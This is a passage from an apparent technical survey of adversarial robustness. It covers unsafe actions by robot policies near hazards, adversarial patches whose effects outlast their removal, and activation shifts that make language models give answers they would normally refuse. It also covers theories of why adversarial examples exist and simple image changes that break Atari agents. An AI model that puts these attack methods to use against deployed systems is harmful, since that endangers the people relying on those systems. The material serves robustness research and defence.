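| None | 94.2% | 0.5% |
| Blur, out of focus | 80.0% | 0.7% |
| Blur, from motion | 78.1% | 1.5% |
| Heavy image compression | 74.4% | 0.6% |
| Black patches over parts of the image | 31.1% | 3.8% |
| Empty instruction | 47.1% | 5.2% |
| Reversed instruction | 46.7% | 5.1% |
| Garbled instruction | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Unrelated instruction | 40.7% | 4.9% |

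The corruptions often stopped the robot from doing its job but caused unsafe behaviour in at most 5.2% of cases. Reporting only task failure would have made them look much more dangerous than they were.

The low rates are partly due to the scenes, since a robot can't pick up a knife if there is no knife on the table. When Zhang and colleagues added a hazardous or fragile object near the robot's usual path and adjusted the object's position up to ten times, the six models they tested behaved unsafely in 65% to 95.5% of trials on average. The violations included grasping a knife, knocking over a wine bottle and putting a book on a hot stove. The images and instructions were accurate, so these failures didn't depend on a false observation.

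More capable models were often more dangerous in these scenes. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the original tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the trials with a hazard. Its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. A model that often fails early in a task has fewer chances to do something unsafe later, such as putting a book on a stove it has switched on. On a real robot arm, adding knives or cups led to unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials, although there were only ten trials per task.

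The corruptions were not adversarial, so these results don't show that perturbed images are harmless.

#### Effects that outlast the perturbation

A perturbation can still affect a robot after the perturbation is removed, because the robot has already moved. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Patch Removal* with an adversarial patch, a small image that an attacker optimises to disrupt the robot's actions. Its size was fixed at about 5% of the camera image. While the patch stayed in view, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on a set of long household tasks fell from 91% to 9%. A patch of the same size with random content reduced the success rate only to 80%.

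Wu and colleagues then removed the patch partway through an episode and let the robot continue with normal images. They began timing when the patch first had a sustained effect on the robot's actions, and compared the results with other disturbances of the same duration. After about two seconds, the share of episodes in which the robot still finished its task was:

| Disturbance before removal | Long tasks | Shorter goal-based tasks |
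|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Patch with random content | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Action errors as large as the adversarial ones, in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Action errors as large as the adversarial ones, in one fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The two rows of artificial action errors are the most informative, because the robot usually recovered from these errors even though they matched the size of the adversarial errors at every decision. The size of a change in action is therefore a poor measure of its consequences, even when the changes last equally long. Wu and colleagues don't identify what made the adversarial errors so much harder to recover from. Pushing steadily in one direction isn't enough to explain it, since the fixed-direction errors did that too.

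The outcome here is task failure, not a broken safety rule. In every failed episode, the robot ran out of time, and no object left the workspace. Some tasks might therefore have succeeded with more time.

The delay also matters for defences. Wu and colleagues trained a modified policy to cope with the patch and switched it on at different times while the patch was still in view. On the long tasks, it rescued 47% of the selected episodes if it took over after 0.4 seconds but only 21% after two seconds, compared with 8% without it. A detector that needs evidence from many frames could raise a correct alarm too late to help.

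### Internal shifts in language models

In a language model, the equivalent of an unsafe outcome is a harmful answer. Researchers can measure perturbations in the text or in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes the text. Work from 2025 and 2026 found that small shifts in these activations can lead a model to give harmful answers that it would normally refuse, but the size of the shift did not reliably predict whether an answer would be misaligned. A shift that changes whether the model refuses may be smaller than one in another direction that changes only the wording.

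## Why the distances are small, and what they say about ordinary use

An ordinarily trained network often changes its output after a perturbation too small to see, yet keeps the same output under random noise many times larger. This could be a defect specific to neural networks or follow from an ordinary error rate in an input space with thousands of dimensions. Which explanation is right matters for policies because ordinary errors also occur without an attack.

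### From noise errors to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the distances are about what the networks' errors on noisy images would predict. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance d from an image, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is present in every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. It exceeds d with probability

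μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore implies a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs n, but the total length of the noise depends on it and is about σ√n. That is 0.17 for an image with three inputs and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, but it leaves the answer unchanged 99% of the time because it is almost parallel to the boundary. For a stacked Atari observation with 28,224 entries, the noise is typically 168 times as long as its component towards the boundary.

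With σ = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image, which predicts a distance of 0.106 to the nearest error. A PGD attack on the same image found an error at 0.12, while the noise had a typical length of 2.8. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noise errors and got another error, 0.33 from the image. Averaging cancels the random parts of the noise and keeps the part the errors share, which points across the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the average of 100 errors would be about 0.30 from the image.

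For many images, they then compared the σ that gave a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most points lay close to the predicted line, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with distances longer than predicted.

Single images can depart much further from the flat-boundary prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network classified a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, this rate would put it at a distance of 0.246, and an attack reached that class at 0.189. But when any wrong class counted as success, an attack reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as indris, so either the network was very unreliable in this noise or the boundary was not flat.

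The expression −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is also the certified radius of a policy that chooses its action by a vote over noisy copies of an observation, when all the dissenting votes go to one action. For the original network, it is only an estimate.

### Why random tests miss a nearby boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that when the boundary is flat and the total length of the noise stays fixed, the chance of crossing it at random falls exponentially with the number of inputs. They also tested networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at each of several maximum lengths:

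| Maximum length, as a multiple of the adversarial perturbation | Images that at least one random perturbation changed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 40.57% |

A tester who tried 2,000 random perturbations five times as long as the adversarial one would have called 97% of these vulnerable images stable.

The last row is still far higher than a flat boundary would give. If the random noise is ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation, a flat boundary would be 5.5 standard deviations away, and at least one of 2,000 draws would cross it for about one image in 30,000. Either the attack overestimated many of the distances, or the boundary comes close to the image in many directions.

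The formula can also estimate the effect of sensor noise from a measured distance. If the nearest input that changes the action is 0.12 away, noise with σ = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, would almost never change the action. Noise with σ = 0.05 would change it in 0.8% of frames, and noise with σ = 0.1 in 12%. Sutton and colleagues' results suggest that the true rates could be higher. A short distance therefore indicates vulnerability to ordinary noise only when the noise in each pixel is not much smaller than the distance.

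### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues object that the noise account doesn't explain where the noise errors come from. They trace adversarial examples to patterns that really predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every input, within a budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is "non-robust".

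Suppose every photograph of a cat contained a faint checkerboard that raised alternate pixels by 0.01 and lowered the rest by 0.01, and every photograph of a dog contained the reverse. The checkerboard would identify the animal perfectly, and a network trained only for accuracy would probably use it. But a change of 0.02 per pixel, about five grey levels, would turn one pattern into the other.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain such features:

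1. Take a training image and choose a new label for it.
2. Add a perturbation, with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that makes an ordinary network give the new label.
3. Store the perturbed image with the new label, which looks wrong to a person.
4. Train a fresh network on these images alone and test it on normal images with correct labels.

The accuracies on normal test images were:

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
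|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each class relabelled as the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. In that training set, the visible content of an image always pointed to the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The patterns the network learned from the perturbations must also have been present in normal images.

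They also built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. A CIFAR-10 network trained on this set in the ordinary way had 48% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original images.

These experiments show that networks use fragile features, but not that every adversarial perturbation relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network could not learn to classify. Korkmaz's explanation of why directions transfer between Atari games applies the same idea to policies. If this explanation is right, a policy can depend on a faint pattern and show no sign of trouble until a new camera or compression setting removes that pattern.

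Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the feature directions overlap. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each one by 0.01 is a change of only 0.2 in ℓ2 norm, but it raises the target by 400 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.4.

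In small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made the models more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly by how accurately a simpler network could reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few features at a time. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Fragile features could be another, since a perturbation could exploit both.

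### When changes must stay realistic

A perturbed image may be one that no camera would produce. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested how much this matters using images of curves, where the task was to say whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers and computed the correct answer, so an attacker could change either the pixels or the numbers. Changing the numbers always gave another realistic image.

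The network trained on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, and its accuracy was:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training with noise, σ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.75% | Not reported |
| Pixels, ℓ2 size 0.15 | 12.86% | 92.84% |
| Numbers behind the curve, most effective size | 94.8% | Not reported |

Confining the attack to realistic images removed over 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were on curves where a small change would alter the correct answer, and many of those were hard for people too. A short distance to the boundary is much less alarming in these cases, because the boundary is close to where it should be.

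Training with noise had a similar effect because the network also learned from slightly altered images. It has worked less well on photographs. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. One likely reason is too little training data. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

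Image size is another factor. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their images, the same change per pixel had an ℓ2 size of 0.30 instead of 0.15, and the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.5%. Robustness is harder to achieve at the larger size because the boundary must be farther away, which requires a lower error rate in noise. With σ = 0.08, the distance formula allows an error rate of 3% for a boundary 0.15 away, but only about one error in 11,000 for a boundary 0.30 away.

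Nobody has an exact description of all realistic photographs, so the experiment is hard to repeat on them. Atari games are a better candidate, because the game program determines which frames can occur. A frame could be very close to the policy's decision boundary in pixel space and still be far from any real frame on the other side.

Networks also give confident answers to a vast range of unrealistic images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a chosen class a probability above 90%. They measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio

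(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along perpendicular directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, a lower ratio went with higher robust accuracy and a longer distance from random noise to the class. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250.

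Salvatore and colleagues conclude that every image is close to every class because each class fills so much of the input space. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The participation ratio doesn't depend on size, so a tiny ball of images would also score close to 3,072. Since the search stops at 90%, an image that needs only a small change remains almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. Part of the link between the ratio and the distance could therefore come from the sampling method.

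The number of input dimensions can't be the whole explanation either, because adversarial training increases the distances without changing that number. Some theorists have proved that, for certain distributions of data, any classifier with a non-zero error rate must have errors close to most inputs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how far this applies to real datasets and concluded that it is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that dimension does have an effect, but also that real data violate key assumptions of the theories.

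### Pixel norms and ordinary changes

A change that looks harmless can be very large under the four norms. If a white bar 16 pixels tall on a black screen moves sideways by one pixel, 16 pixels turn white and 16 turn black. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1 and its ℓ2 size is √32, or about 5.7. Changing every entry of a stacked Atari observation by one grey level has an ℓ2 size of only 0.66. A policy could resist every perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.66 and still fail when its camera moves slightly.

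*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested such changes on double-DQN agents in five Atari games. The changes included slight rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, blur, compression artefacts, altered brightness and contrast, and a perspective change that moved the corners of the screen by up to three pixels. None required access to the agent's network.

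Korkmaz measured the size of each change with LPIPS, which runs both images through an image-recognition network and compares its internal activations, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. Each cell gives the impact on the score, from 0 for no loss to 1 for the game's minimum score, followed by the LPIPS distance:

| Game | Carlini-Wagner | Perspective | Rotation | Blur | Brightness and contrast |
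|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 / 0.066 | 1.00 / 0.040 | 1.00 / 0.052 | 0.98 / 0.167 | 0.97 / 0.031 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 / 0.262 | 0.87 / 0.012 | 0.64 / 0.028 | 0.64 / 0.071 | 0.91 / 0.011 |
| Pong | 1.00 / 0.613 | 1.00 / 0.014 | 0.99 / 0.102 | 1.00 / 0.035 | 1.00 / 0.219 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 / 0.271 | 0.97 / 0.042 | 0.94 / 0.042 | 0.95 / 0.144 | 0.95 / 0.215 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 / 0.134 | 0.62 / 0.044 | 0.58 / 0.102 | 0.59 / 0.201 | 0.66 / 0.105 |

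The simple changes did about as much harm as the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, and more in JamesBond. Counting shifts and compression as well, 27 of the 30 combinations of game and change had a smaller LPIPS distance than the attack. (The rotation distances for Pong and TimePilot are identical down to the standard error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

The harm to the scores is clear, but the comparison of distances is doubtful. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a pixel norm, so an attack that minimised LPIPS might find much smaller perceptual distances. LPIPS is also based on people's judgements of photographs, not of game screens, where the right action can depend on a ball a few pixels wide. In Riverraid, the brightness change multiplied every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On a 0 to 255 scale, this turns every pixel darker than about 115 black, which is hardly mild,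 yet its LPIPS distance was smaller than the attack's.

Korkmaz also chose the strengths by hand for each game, such as a rotation of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot. The results therefore show that damaging changes of these kinds exist, but not how often a policy would encounter them. Estimating that frequency would require a probability model of the disturbances, as in adaptive stress testing. An Atari emulator never rotates its screen, so for these agents the changes are outside ordinary use. For a robot with a camera they would be routine, although its designers would probably include them in training.

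Korkmaz repeated the tests in BankHeist and Pong on SA-DDQN agents and on agents trained with RADIAL, another defence based on bounds on the action values. At the strengths in the table, almost every change ruined the performance of both ordinary and defended agents, so their results could not differ much. The main exception was blur, which in BankHeist had an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary agent and 0.003 on the SA-DDQN agent.

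The differences appeared when Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Over a wide range, the ordinary agents did better than the defended ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made a defended agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. These changes are larger than the ones SA-DDQN trains against, but the results suggest that the training made the agent more fragile in a direction it didn't cover.

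Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian blur from 75% to 82%, but lowered it from 86% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast. This fits the idea that robust training makes a network rely on broad patterns instead of fine detail, because blur mostly removes detail, while a loss of contrast also weakens the broad patterns.
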